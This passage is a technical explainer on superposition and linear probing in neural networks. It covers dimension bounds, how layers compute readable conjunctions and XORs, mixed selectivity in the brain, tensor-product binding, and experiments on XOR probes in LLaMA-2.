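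The proof of the lower bound starts with a table that has a row for each probe and a column for each feature. Each entry is the inner product of that probe's vector and that feature's representation vector. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 so that each probe responds to its own feature. All other entries are interference. Because the vectors have d coordinates, the table has at most d linearly independent rows. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a large table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have many linearly independent rows. If d is too small, some interference entry must therefore exceed ε/k.

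One such entry isn't enough to produce an error of ε, which takes k of them. Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's result to every group of m/(4k + 1) features, or about 12,300 when m is a million and k is 20. Each group must contain an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, then guarantees enough interfering pairs that at least one probe has large interference from 2k features. At least k of these entries have the same sign, so an input that activates those k features shifts the reading by more than ε.

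The theorem leaves the constant factor unspecified, so it describes how the required number of dimensions grows but does not give a minimum for any particular model.

### Thresholds, ReLUs and unusual directions

Garg and colleagues show that linear probes need nearly as many dimensions to classify features as to return values near 0 or 1. For binary features, with a separate threshold for each probe and k below √m, the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k). The introduction to that part of the paper omits the division by log k, but the theorem includes it.

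To see why, we can scale each probe so that it outputs 1 when only its own feature is active. Its threshold must then be below 1, and it can't be below 0 because the probe must reject an input with no features. If d is too small, k other features can each add more than 1/k to some probe's output, which lifts it above the threshold even when the probe's own feature is absent. The printed proof covers only this positive interference. If the interference is negative, k − 1 features that each subtract more than 1/(k − 1) can push the output below 0 when the probe's own feature is present, so the argument still works with a cutoff of 1/(k − 1) instead of 1/k.

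Adding a bias and an activation function such as the ReLU to the probe doesn't help either. A function that never decreases can't reverse the order of two readings, so if a probe with a ReLU can separate inputs with a feature from those without, a linear probe with the right threshold can too.

This is compatible with toy models in which a ReLU is essential. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, where two binary features, A and B, share one dimension and the activation is a − b. A ReLU returns the value of A correctly unless both features are active, which is very rare if the features are sparse. Without a ReLU, no linear readout can explain more than half of the variance in A, however sparse the features are, because B shifts the reading whenever it is active. But a threshold of 0.5 on a − b also classifies A correctly unless both features are active, so the ReLU makes the returned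 values more accurate without improving the classification.

The lower bound allows some surprising arrangements because interference depends on the overlap between one feature's probe vector and another's representation vector, not on the angle between the two features' representation vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's representation and probe vectors can be nearly perpendicular while the representation vectors of different features all point in nearly the same direction.

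A slightly simplified version of their construction starts with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁ to c_m, each serving as both the representation vector and the probe vector for one feature. It then adds two new dimensions. Every representation vector gets the entry 3 in the first new dimension and 0 in the second, and every probe vector gets 0 in the first and 3 in the second. The readings stay the same, because wherever one vector has a 3 the other has a 0. However, the cosine between a feature's representation vector and its probe vector falls from 1 to 0.1, and the cosine between the representation vectors of different features rises to about 0.9.

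These vectors have a length of √10, and the longer probe vectors also amplify noise. A further result from the paper rules out this arrangement when all vectors have a length close to 1 and the error is small. Each feature's two vectors must then nearly coincide, and different features must have nearly perpendicular vectors. One therefore can't infer interference from similar representation vectors without also knowing how long the vectors are.

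### What pairs of concepts cost

A network could make every combination of two features readable by giving each pair its own direction and adding that vector whenever both features are true. A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, but the total number of pairs matters little because the required number of dimensions depends on its logarithm, which is only about twice the logarithm of a million. The number of active pairs matters much more. When 20 features are active, so are 190 pairs, and the activation is a sum of 210 vectors instead of 20. In general, k active features form about k²/2 pairs. The number of dimensions required by the worst-case guarantee grows with the square of the number of active vectors, so it grows as k⁴ for pairs. For triples it would grow as k⁶, because the number of active triples grows as k³, reaching 1,140 with 20 active features.

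The lower bound of Garg and colleagues doesn't settle whether pairs require k⁴. It assumes that any set of features can be active together, but the active pairs always consist of every pair among the k active features. An arrangement that exploits this regularity might need less than k⁴.

The two guarantees for random vectors show how much the task matters. The table gives the number of dimensions for a million features with 20 active at once. The second column covers every possible input, and the third covers one given input. With the number of dimensions listed in either column, at least half of all random choices of vectors succeed.

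| What the probes must read | Every input | One given input |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature, with an error below 0.5 | 91,000 | 2,400 |
| Each feature, with an error below 0.25 | 363,000 | 9,700 |
| Each feature and each pair, with an error below 0.5 | 19 million | 48,000 |

The middle row is enough to classify any "A and B" or "A and not B", because a probe can add or subtract the readings of the two features without a separate direction for the pair. A separate reading for every product AB, which XOR also needs, requires the last row. With only 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference from 210 vectors would be about 0.23, and 1.4 per cent of the absent pairs would have readings above 0.5. On every input, about seven billion pairs would appear active when only 190 were.

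Storing only some of the pairs takes far fewer dimensions. If no more than 10 stored pairs are active along with the 20 features, about 6,800 dimensions are enough for a given input, even if those 10 can be any of the 5 × 10¹¹. A network therefore has room for very many specific conjunctions, provided that few of them are true of any one text.

"A and not B" holds whenever A is one of the k active features and B is one of the m − k absent ones, so it is true of k(m − k) pairs at once, or about 20 million in the example. If each had its own random direction, the typical interference in 4,096 dimensions would be about 70, compared with a signal of 1. But the network doesn't need these directions, because the value of "A and not B" is A − AB. If the network stores only the features and pairs that are present, a probe can subtract the reading of "A and B" from the reading of A, and the error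 at most doubles.

### Having room and using it

These calculations concern how many concepts a space can hold. Whether a network uses that capacity depends on its training, and the clearest evidence comes from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Each model compressed a list of feature values x into a shorter activation h = Wx and was trained to reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the columns of the matrix W are the representation vectors and b is a list of constants. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training penalised errors on some features more heavily than on others.

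With 20 features and five dimensions, a model without the ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. The model with the ReLU did the same when the features were always active. As the features became sparser, it also stored less important ones, at first by giving pairs of features exactly opposite vectors. Models with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly. Elhage and colleagues warn that it's very unclear how far these findings generalise to real networks.

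The evidence from real networks is less direct. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are sums of a few sparse features. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, the set of features is essentially unique, in the sense that any other exact description with fewer features in total must use at least twice as many on some inputs. The theory predicts that sparse autoencoders of different sizes should find many of the same features. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the features found by autoencoders with some 4,000 features also appeared in all five larger ones, the largest of which had 131,072. This supports the theory, but the paper acknowledges that its theorem doesn't prove that such features exist.

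In the paper's main example, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel part of the first. Concepts that sometimes occur apart therefore tend to get separate words, and by analogy separate directions. This is a reason not to replace A and B with their conjunction, AB, but a network might still store AB in addition to them. The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that every combination of k features can occur, and AB can never be active without A and B.

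The toy models show most plainly that a concept isn't linearly readable just because the space has room for it. Their activation Wx is a linear function of the features, so it can't contain a product term however many dimensions are free, and no linear probe can read XOR from it. The space may contain 4 × 10¹⁷ nearly perpendicular directions, but a probe along an unused one picks up only interference and noise. To make the product AB readable, the network has to compute it with a nonlinear step and add the result to the activation.

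## How does a network make a conjunction readable?

A single neuron can compute the product of two features, each 0 or 1, by adding them, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. A second neuron can subtract one feature from the other before its ReLU.

| Case | ReLU(a + b − 1) | ReLU(a − b) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron outputs "A and B", which is the product ab, and the second outputs "A and not B". In a transformer, a layer multiplies each neuron's output by that neuron's own vector and adds the result to the activation. If the first neuron's vector is u_AB, the layer adds the product term ab·u_AB, which lets a linear probe return the value of the conjunction exactly.

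### One neuron for each pair

A network could give every pair of features its own neuron, but even a thousand features would require 499,500 neurons. Each neuron would also have to read its two features from an activation that holds many others in superposition.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions that takes when the representation vectors are random and a random set of k features is active. Each pair of features has a unit that adds the two features' readings and compares the sum with a threshold. A linear probe for "A and B" does the same, so the results also apply to a collection of probes, one for each pair.

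For a million features with 20 active, their formulas give about 4,700 dimensions if every unit has a threshold of 1.5 and all 5 × 10¹¹ units must be right on a typical input. This figure is rough because the formulas are approximations for large k. The best common threshold lowers it to about 3,200. That threshold is slightly above 1.5 because about 20 million pairs have exactly one active feature and only 190 have two, so there are many more chances for false positives. If the network applies a threshold to each feature separately before combining the results, about 1,200 dimensions are enough. As with random vectors in general, the requirement grows with k² instead of k if the units must be right on every possible input.

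Errors in such a system come in bursts, because an unusually high reading for one absent feature can cause errors in every pair that combines it with an active feature. In one simulation with an extremely large number of features, Li and colleagues found no errors on any of 4,096 inputs, although the expected number of errors per input was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The average is that high because extremely rare inputs produce enormous numbers of errors.

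### Sharing neurons between pairs

A layer can linearly represent the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Hänni and colleagues call this task the *universal AND* and assume that at most k of the m features are active at once.

In their construction, each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features. It adds up the values in its subset, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is above zero when at least two features in the subset are active. To read "A and B", a probe averages the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both A and B.

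Suppose that there are 1,000 features, three of them active, and 10,000 neurons, and that each neuron includes each feature with probability p = 0.05. A neuron's subset then has about 50 features, and a pair has about 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons in common. If A and B are both active, these neurons all output at least 1, and a few output 2 because their subsets also contain the third active feature. If only A is active, most of them output 0, but those whose subsets contain another active feature output 1 or 2. The average readings are:

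| Active features in the pair | Average reading |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.05 |
| One | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.007 |

The reading for a pair with one active feature typically differs from its average by about 0.06, depending on which subsets overlap. The layer therefore uses 10,000 neurons to represent nearly half a million conjunctions, with a typical error well below the limit of 1/4 for a readout without product terms.

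The error stays small when few features are active. When only one feature of a pair is active, the average reading is (k − 1)p, because each of the other k − 1 active features is in a neuron's subset with probability p. With 20 active features, this reading rises to 0.95, close to the reading for a complete pair when three features are active. A smaller p reduces the error, but the layer then needs more neurons so that every pair still shares enough of them. With a million neurons and p = 0.005, a pair still shares 25 neurons and the error is a tenth as large.

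The number of features m hardly matters for a typical pair, but it affects the guarantee because, with more pairs, it is more likely that at least one has too few neurons or unusually bad overlaps. Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed k, a width of about (log m)⁸/ε² is enough for an error below ε. This width is *polylogarithmic* in m, meaning that it grows like a power of log m. The guarantee is of little use for small networks. For 1,000 features, (log m)⁸ is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs. Even ignoring the factor 1/ε² and the unstated constant, the width is smaller than the number of pairs only above about 10,000 features.

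The same idea works for larger conjunctions. For triples, each neuron subtracts 2 instead of 1, and the probe averages the neurons whose subsets contain all three features. With p = 0.05, it takes 200,000 neurons for each triple to have 25 such neurons.

### Inputs in superposition and deeper circuits

The construction so far assumes that the layer receives each feature as a separate number. If the features are in superposition, each neuron adds up readings that contain interference, including those of all the absent features in its subset.

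For random representation vectors in d dimensions, the interference in a neuron's sum is typically about √(pmk/d), because the neuron's subset contains pm features. With a million features, three of them active, and 25 neurons shared by each pair, keeping the interference below 0.25 requires about 390,000 dimensions and as many neurons. The required width grows as m^(2/3) in this estimate. Averaging over the 25 neurons doesn't remove the interference completely, because the ReLU removes negative errors but keeps positive ones.

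Hänni and colleagues' theorem for inputs in superposition gives a smaller width, about √m ignoring logarithmic factors, and lets the designer choose the representation vectors. Their abstract gives m^(2/3) for the same single-layer task, so readers will see both figures quoted.

In a deep network, errors also accumulate from one layer to the next. An AND neuron adds the errors of its two inputs, so each layer can double the error. An initial error of 0.01 can grow to 0.64 after six layers, which is too large to distinguish 0 from 1. Two neurons can correct this for a single feature with reading x, because 2ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2ReLU(x − 3/4) turns every reading below 1/4 into 0 and every reading above 3/4 into 1. A layer with more features than neurons doesn't have two neurons for each feature. Hänni and colleagues prove that a shared error-correction layer can still shrink the interference by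 a large factor if m is at most about d^(3/2). A network of width about m^(2/3)k² that alternates such layers with layers of ANDs can compute a logical circuit with m features per layer and very many layers, on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

They mention weak evidence for error correction in a real model. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, small changes to an activation barely affected the output, as one would expect if later layers removed them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites more recent perturbation experiments on large language models, which suggest that the models correct specific features.

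### Untrained layers

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random, untrained weights makes all pairwise ANDs linearly readable, so the subsets don't have to be designed.

Suppose each neuron has a weight for each feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only A and B can be active. The weights for A and B have the same sign in some neurons and opposite signs in others. The table gives the average output of each group.

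| Case | Same sign | Opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

If only A is active, the sign of a neuron's weight for B makes no difference, so neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign have the same average output as neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If both features are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other. Half of these sums are strongly positive and half strongly negative, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves a high average. Weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so their neurons have a lower average. A probe that adds the outputs of the same-sign neurons and subtracts those of the opposite-sign neurons is therefore zero unless both features are active.

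Other active features add noise and weaken the signal. With 20 active features, the difference for a complete pair falls to about 0.12, and keeping the typical error at a tenth of that takes about 200,000 neurons. This particular probe returns a fixed value for a complete pair only if the number of active features stays constant. If that number varies, a threshold can still separate complete pairs from incomplete ones, given enough neurons.

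The theorem assumes that each feature has its own input, and a corollary extends it to suitable encodings in superposition. The inner product of a neuron's random weight vector with a feature's representation vector acts as the neuron's random weight for that feature. With such encodings, the number of features can be any fixed power of the number of dimensions.

These results weaken the case that a readable conjunction is something the network has learned. A probe for "A and B" could succeed simply because the features passed through a wide nonlinear layer, so researchers should compare it with the same probe on a network with random weights.

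### How many conjunctions a network can compute

A universal AND layer makes all pairs readable, but particular pairs are selected only when probes are applied. A network that uses particular conjunctions, such as "first name Michael and surname Jordan", has to select them itself and pass them on in superposition. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved that this takes far more neurons than storing the results does.

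The proof counts the possible tasks. Suppose a network must compute one million specific conjunctions, each of two features out of a million. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairs, so the number of possible lists of conjunctions is about (5 × 10¹¹)^1,000,000. Different lists require different weights, so the weights must hold about 39 million bits to distinguish them all. If each weight has 8 bits, the network needs nearly 5 million weights. A single layer with as many inputs as neurons would then need at least 2,200 neurons. Up to constant factors, the bound also holds for networks that are wrong on some inputs.

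With 100 times as many features and conjunctions, the minimum rises to about 25,500 neurons. Random vectors need only 30 per cent more dimensions to store the features for one given input with 20 active. In general, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n conjunctions, whereas the number of features they can store grows exponentially with n.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit, computing q conjunctions without error using on the order of √q·log q neurons, with inputs and outputs both in superposition. The construction assumes very sparse inputs, and the required network size grows with k·2^k, where k is the number of active features. This factor is 8 for two active features but about 21 million for 20, so the construction gives no realistic estimate for a language model.

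The polylogarithmic width for the universal AND is consistent with the lower bound because computing all pairs is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to encode which pairs to compute. The information about which pairs matter is in the probes, each of which averages its own list of neurons. Adler and Shavit note that an earlier algorithm by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni beats their bound by keeping both the inputs and the outputs out of superposition.

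Their construction also uses random subsets of neurons, but often assigns each subset to a conjunction instead of a feature. The layer routes both of the conjunction's features to its subset, which they call an *output channel*, and the neurons there add the two values, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU. This works well if each feature takes part in few conjunctions. A feature that takes part in many would reach too many of the layer's neurons, so for such features the network uses subsets assigned to the feature, as Hänni and colleagues do.

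### What trained networks learn

Gradient descent, the standard training method, may not find any of these constructions. Adam Newgas tested this in *Compressed Computation* by training a small network with 1,000 neurons on the universal AND task, using 100 features with exactly three active at a time. A linear readout had to return the AND of each of the 4,950 feature pairs. The input features were not in superposition.

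The network learned a solution in which every neuron takes input from every feature. Each weight has one of two values, about 0.1 for three quarters of the weights and about −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which features get which. For any two features A and B, this divides the neurons into four classes. With a constant of 0.05 added before the ReLU and no other active features, their outputs are:

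| Weights for A and B | Share of neurons | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To get "A and B", the readout adds the average outputs of the first and fourth classes, subtracts those of the second and third, and multiplies the result by 4. For "neither", the four outputs of 0.05 cancel. For "A only", the 0.15 from the first class cancels the 0.15 from the second, and for "B only" it cancels the 0.15 from the third. For "both", only the first class has any output, 0.25, so the readout is 4 × 0.25 = 1.

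This readout adds the same-sign neurons and subtracts the opposite-sign neurons, as the readout for an untrained layer does. Newgas found similar readout weights when he froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. Training improved the loss by only a constant factor. Other combinations of the four classes give other logical functions of A and B, since the four rows of outputs are linearly independent.

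Newgas argues that the dense solution works better than the sparse one when few features are active. Each neuron in the dense circuit is noisier because it takes every input, but the readout can average over all 1,000 neurons instead of a small subset. In his approximate analysis, the variance of the reading is proportional to k²/d for the dense circuit and to k/(√d·(log m)²) for the sparse one. His experiment doesn't clearly compare the two, though, because the formula of Hänni and colleagues gives p = 0.67 for 100 features and 1,000 neurons, so their construction wouldn't be sparse at this size either.

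The dense circuit begins to break down at about 10 active features out of 100, especially when the layer has no more neurons than features. In some networks, the first layer then barely changes and the readout does all the computation. Others return roughly 0.4(a + b), which is 0, 0.4 or 0.8 when neither, one or both features are active. Newgas gave these three cases equal weight in training, and 0.4 is the factor that minimises the squared error of an additive readout without a constant. These networks therefore compute the best additive approximation to the conjunction instead of a product.

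Other small trained networks show the sparse strategy. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) decoded several networks trained by gradient descent on logical functions and found features sharing neurons through overlapping channels. Adler and Shavit regard this as evidence that training can discover the output channels they describe.

Researchers have disagreed more about a task without conjunctions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a network with 50 neurons that had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the advantage to a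 flaw in the set-up, a noisy connection around the layer that mixed the inputs into one another's targets. The network used this mixing, and its advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

One of those researchers, Stefan Heimersheim, then found a version that does share its neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the faulty connection and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either have an error of 1 on half its outputs and none on the rest, or an error of 0.8 on all of them. The first option has the lower average squared error (0.5 against 0.64), but the second has the lower average fourth power (0.41 against 0.5).

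With squared errors, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the others. With errors raised to the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/26 of the loss of the best solution without shared neurons. Each input activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 of these sets. When the researchers moved one input's neuron values onto another input's set of the same size, the network's largest output was always the one for the second input.

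This solution closely resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, but it computes functions of single inputs, so it doesn't show that training produces sparse circuits for conjunctions. It also depends on an unusual training objective. Newgas's network is more direct evidence about learned conjunctions, and its solution was dense.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists had studied the same effect in animals. A neuron has *mixed selectivity* if it responds to several variables at once, such as which object a monkey saw and whether it came first or second. The mixing is linear if the neuron's response is a sum of separate effects, one for each variable, and nonlinear otherwise.

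Only nonlinear mixing adds a product term. Suppose a neuron fires 5 times per second when neither A nor B is present, 10 times when either is present alone, and 30 times when both are. Its firing rate is 5 + 5a + 5b + 15ab, where a and b are 1 when A and B are present and 0 otherwise. A linear readout can use other neurons that respond only to A or only to B to subtract the separate effects, leaving the product term. If the neuron instead fired 15 times per second when both were present, its rate would be 5 + 5a + 5b, and it would give a linear readout nothing that the other neurons didn't already provide.

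*The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. Many neurons had diverse forms of nonlinear mixed selectivity. This made the population's activity high-dimensional, so a linear readout could implement many more functions of the task variables than it could have from specialised neurons. The dimension fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This correlation links the product terms to behaviour, but it can't show that losing them caused the mistakes. *Why Neurons Mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) developed the general argument that diverse nonlinear responses let a simple readout produce many different outputs from the same population.

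### Binding words to roles

A sum of word vectors can't distinguish "the dog chases the cat" from "the cat chases the dog", because both contain the same words. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed *tensor-product representations*, which solve this. Each word, or *filler*, has a vector f, and each position, or *role*, has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r combines a word's vector with the vector for its position in a table of the products of every entry of f with every entry of r. The sum of these tables represents the sentence.

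For example, let "dog" be (1, 0) and "cat" be (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). Rows stand for words and columns for roles.

| | Dog chases cat: subject | Dog chases cat: object | Cat chases dog: subject | Cat chases dog: object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear probe that picks out the entry for "cat" and "subject" returns 1 for the second sentence and 0 for the first. It can read this conjunction because binding has already multiplied the word and the role. If the vectors don't give each word-role pair its own entry, the probe first multiplies the table by an *unbinding* vector, whose inner product is 1 with the desired role and 0 with all others. This linear operation recovers the word in that role.

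Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether current models have this structure. They fitted a tensor-product representation, followed by a linear map, to each model's activations for sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. The fit explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in three text-embedding models and more than 60 per cent in three language models, for which they used the activation at the final full stop.

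The researchers then built linear probes from the fitted representation, without training them on labels. Each probe reverses the linear map, unbinds a role such as "subject" and compares the result with the vectors of the possible words. These probes were largely as accurate as trained ones. The researchers also changed the subject encoded in an activation by adding the difference that the fit predicted. This had almost the same effect on the language models' answers as copying in the activation from another sentence.

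The sentences all have the same structure, however, so a model could simply have a separate direction for each word in each role, which would require only 159 directions. In the tensor-product account, these directions also share components, so "actor" contributes the same filler vector whether it is subject or object. The constructed probes support this because they reuse the filler vectors across roles. In a further experiment, the fit also generalised to combinations of words and roles missing from its training data.

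Binding makes "the actor is the subject" readable as a single feature. The representation adds these word-role features together rather than multiplying them, so "the actor is the subject and the chef is the object" is still a conjunction of two separate features. A linear probe can use a threshold to separate cases where both are true from the rest, but outputting the conjunction's value requires another nonlinear step.

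## Do language models make XORs of unrelated features readable?

In January 2024, Sam Marks, whose work with Tegmark on true and false statements came up earlier, found that linear probes could read XORs of unrelated features. He had expected them to fail and ran the experiment to prove it. The result is surprising because a network has no evident reason to compute the product of two unrelated features. It does have a reason to compute the product of "first name Michael" and "surname Jordan", because the result identifies a person.

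The disagreement began with *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method for finding truth in a model's activations without labelled examples. CCS takes each question in two versions, one answered "true" and one answered "false". It subtracts the average activation of each version, which removes the linear trace of the answer word, and then looks for a direction that gives the two versions opposite readings. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, added an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to each question. CCS then found a direction that depended on this word instead of the truth. A probe for "banana" alone couldn't have given the two versions opposite readings, because both contain the same irrelevant word. The XOR of "banana" and "true" does differ between them, so CCS must have found a direction for that XOR.

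Shah didn't think this was strange, because a linear readout can return any logical function of A and B if a network has separate directions for A, B and their XOR. He thought a network might therefore build such directions by default. Marks examined the strongest form of the idea, that whenever a language model makes two features readable, it also makes their XOR readable, even if it has no use for the XOR. Shah had claimed this only for the banana case, and guessed that XORs were a common pattern. Marks counted a feature as linearly represented if a probe could classify it accurately, which is closer to separability than to the stricter standard with error ε.

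### Alice, Bob and "not"

Marks used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and their 1,500 negations. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the affirmative statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each input had three binary features: whether it started with "Alice" (has_alice), whether it contained "not" (has_not), and whether it was true (label).

| Prefix | Statement | has_alice | has_not | XOR of the two |
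|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | The city of Calgary is in Canada. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice | The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice | The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela. | 1 | 1 | 0 |

He ran the statements through LLaMA-2-13B and took the activation at layer 14 on the final full stop, a vector of 5,120 numbers. He trained probes by logistic regression on 80 per cent of the statements and tested them on the rest. The XOR probes were perfect or nearly perfect on the held-out statements, where a probe without a product term could have reached at most 75 per cent. The held-out test is essential because, with about 2,400 training statements and 5,120 dimensions, a probe could probably have fitted any labels on the training set.

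"has_not XOR label" is true exactly when the named city lies in the named country, since that makes an affirmative statement true and a negated one false. Judging the statement requires this fact, so it is not surprising that a model would compute it. "has_alice XOR has_not" is more surprising because it has no such meaning, and Marks regarded it as important for that reason.

Marks then centred the affirmative and negated statements separately, subtracting each group's average activation from every statement in it. This makes has_not practically unreadable and gives a stricter test of the XOR. Suppose has_alice adds u_A, has_not adds u_B, and there is no product term. After centring, all "Alice" statements lie at u_A/2 and all "Bob" statements at −u_A/2, with or without "not", so no probe can do better than 50 per cent on the XOR. With a product term u_AB, the negated "Alice" statements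 lie at (u_A + u_AB)/2 instead, and the negated "Bob" statements at −(u_A + u_AB)/2. A direction w with w·u_A = 1 and w·u_AB = −2 then gives 1/2 whenever the XOR is true and −1/2 whenever it's false. His probes still classified both "has_alice XOR has_not" and "has_not XOR label" well after centring.

The result also held when he put the name at the end of the statement and took the activation there. In another version, he used random text generated by LLaMA, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Probes could also read the XOR of these two words.

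The XOR accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than the features that made it up. Marks used principal component analysis, which ranks perpendicular directions by how much the activations vary along them. The feature has_not appeared on the first component and has_alice on the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

### Does a readable XOR stop probes from generalising?

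Marks had doubted the claim partly because it seemed to imply that linear probes should fail on any new kind of data. Suppose a network represents A, B and their XOR along perpendicular unit vectors v_A, v_B and v_X, and a researcher trains a probe for A on texts that all lack B. In these texts the XOR always equals A, so the activations lie at 0 and at v_A + v_X. Logistic regression finds the direction that joins them, v_A + v_X.

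| Case | Position in the cube (A, B, XOR) | Reading along v_A + v_X |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| A only | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| B only | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The threshold is 1, halfway between the two training readings. If every test text has B, all readings are 1 whether or not A is present, so the probe scores 50 per cent. B could be any property that didn't vary in the training data, such as whether the text is about geography.

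Real probes usually do better than this. A truth probe that Marks trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, although probes trained on affirmative statements transferred less well to negated ones. The difference is probably due to *salience*, which is how much activations vary along a direction. If v_X has length s instead of 1, the readings for neither, A only, B only and both are 0, 1 + s², s² and 1. The threshold is (1 + s²)/2, which is also halfway between s² and 1, so without noise the probe classifies all four cases correctly for any s below 1. The table gives the error rates with noise of standard deviation 0.2 in every direction.

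| Salience of the XOR, s | Error without B | Error with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.07% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.02% | 50% |

A more salient XOR makes the probe look better in training and fail more often once B appears.

Shah made the same point without the numbers. If A is twice as salient as the XOR, it still outweighs the XOR after the XOR reverses, so the probe is only somewhat less confident. He distinguished basic features from derived ones, such as most XORs, and expected basic features to be more salient because training gives more of the network's resources to features that improve its predictions. A few XORs could be useful enough to count as basic. The principal components in Marks's data are consistent with this account, but they don't explain why basic features are more salient.

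Salience matters even when the directions aren't perpendicular. Let m be the average effect of A on the activation, and let x be half the difference between its effects without and with B. A then adds m + x when B is absent and m − x when B is present. A probe trained without B has the direction m + x, and the gap between its readings for A and not-A is |m + x|² without B and |m|² − |x|² with B. Suppose the network stores "A and B" along its own direction, perpendicular to u_A and u_B. XOR is then readable without error, but the probe trained without B has the direction u_A and its gap stays the same when B appears, so it generalises perfectly even though XOR is readable.

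Marks accepted that salience helps but thought some of the problem remained, because a probe's direction would still depend on features that never varied in training. Many faint XORs can add up. If n features are absent from the training data and each has an XOR with A of salience s, the probe picks up all n XORs. When all n features appear at once, the gap between the probe's readings with and without A is 1 − ns² times A's own contribution. At s = 0.1, that is 99 per cent of A's contribution with one new feature, 50 per cent with 50, and zero with 100. This would fit Marks's remark that probes generalise worse the further the test data are from the training data, although ordinary correlations in the training data would produce the same pattern.

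A penalty on large weights also helps probes for a basic feature to survive, because the XOR needs larger weights, as *Compressed Computation* found. In that paper's trained network, a readout needs these weights on the average output of each of the four classes of neurons:

| Weights for A and B | Readout for A | Readout for XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
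| −0.25 and 0.1 | −4 | 6.7 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | −2.7 | −13.3 |

The XOR weights, when divided among the individual neurons, form a vector about 3.5 times as long as the one for A. Newgas notes that penalizing the weights' absolute values instead of their squares can reverse the preference for A in some networks.

As in the cube, however, logistic regression on data without B learns a mixture of these two options. For the idealised neuron outputs in this network, with the training readings scaled to 0 and 1, the mixture gives 0.48 for "B only" and 1.35 for "both". The gap is 0.87, so the probe still ranks inputs with A above those without. But "B only" is just below the threshold of 0.5, so a little noise would cause many false positives. Most of the damage comes from B raising both readings, which could happen without any product term.

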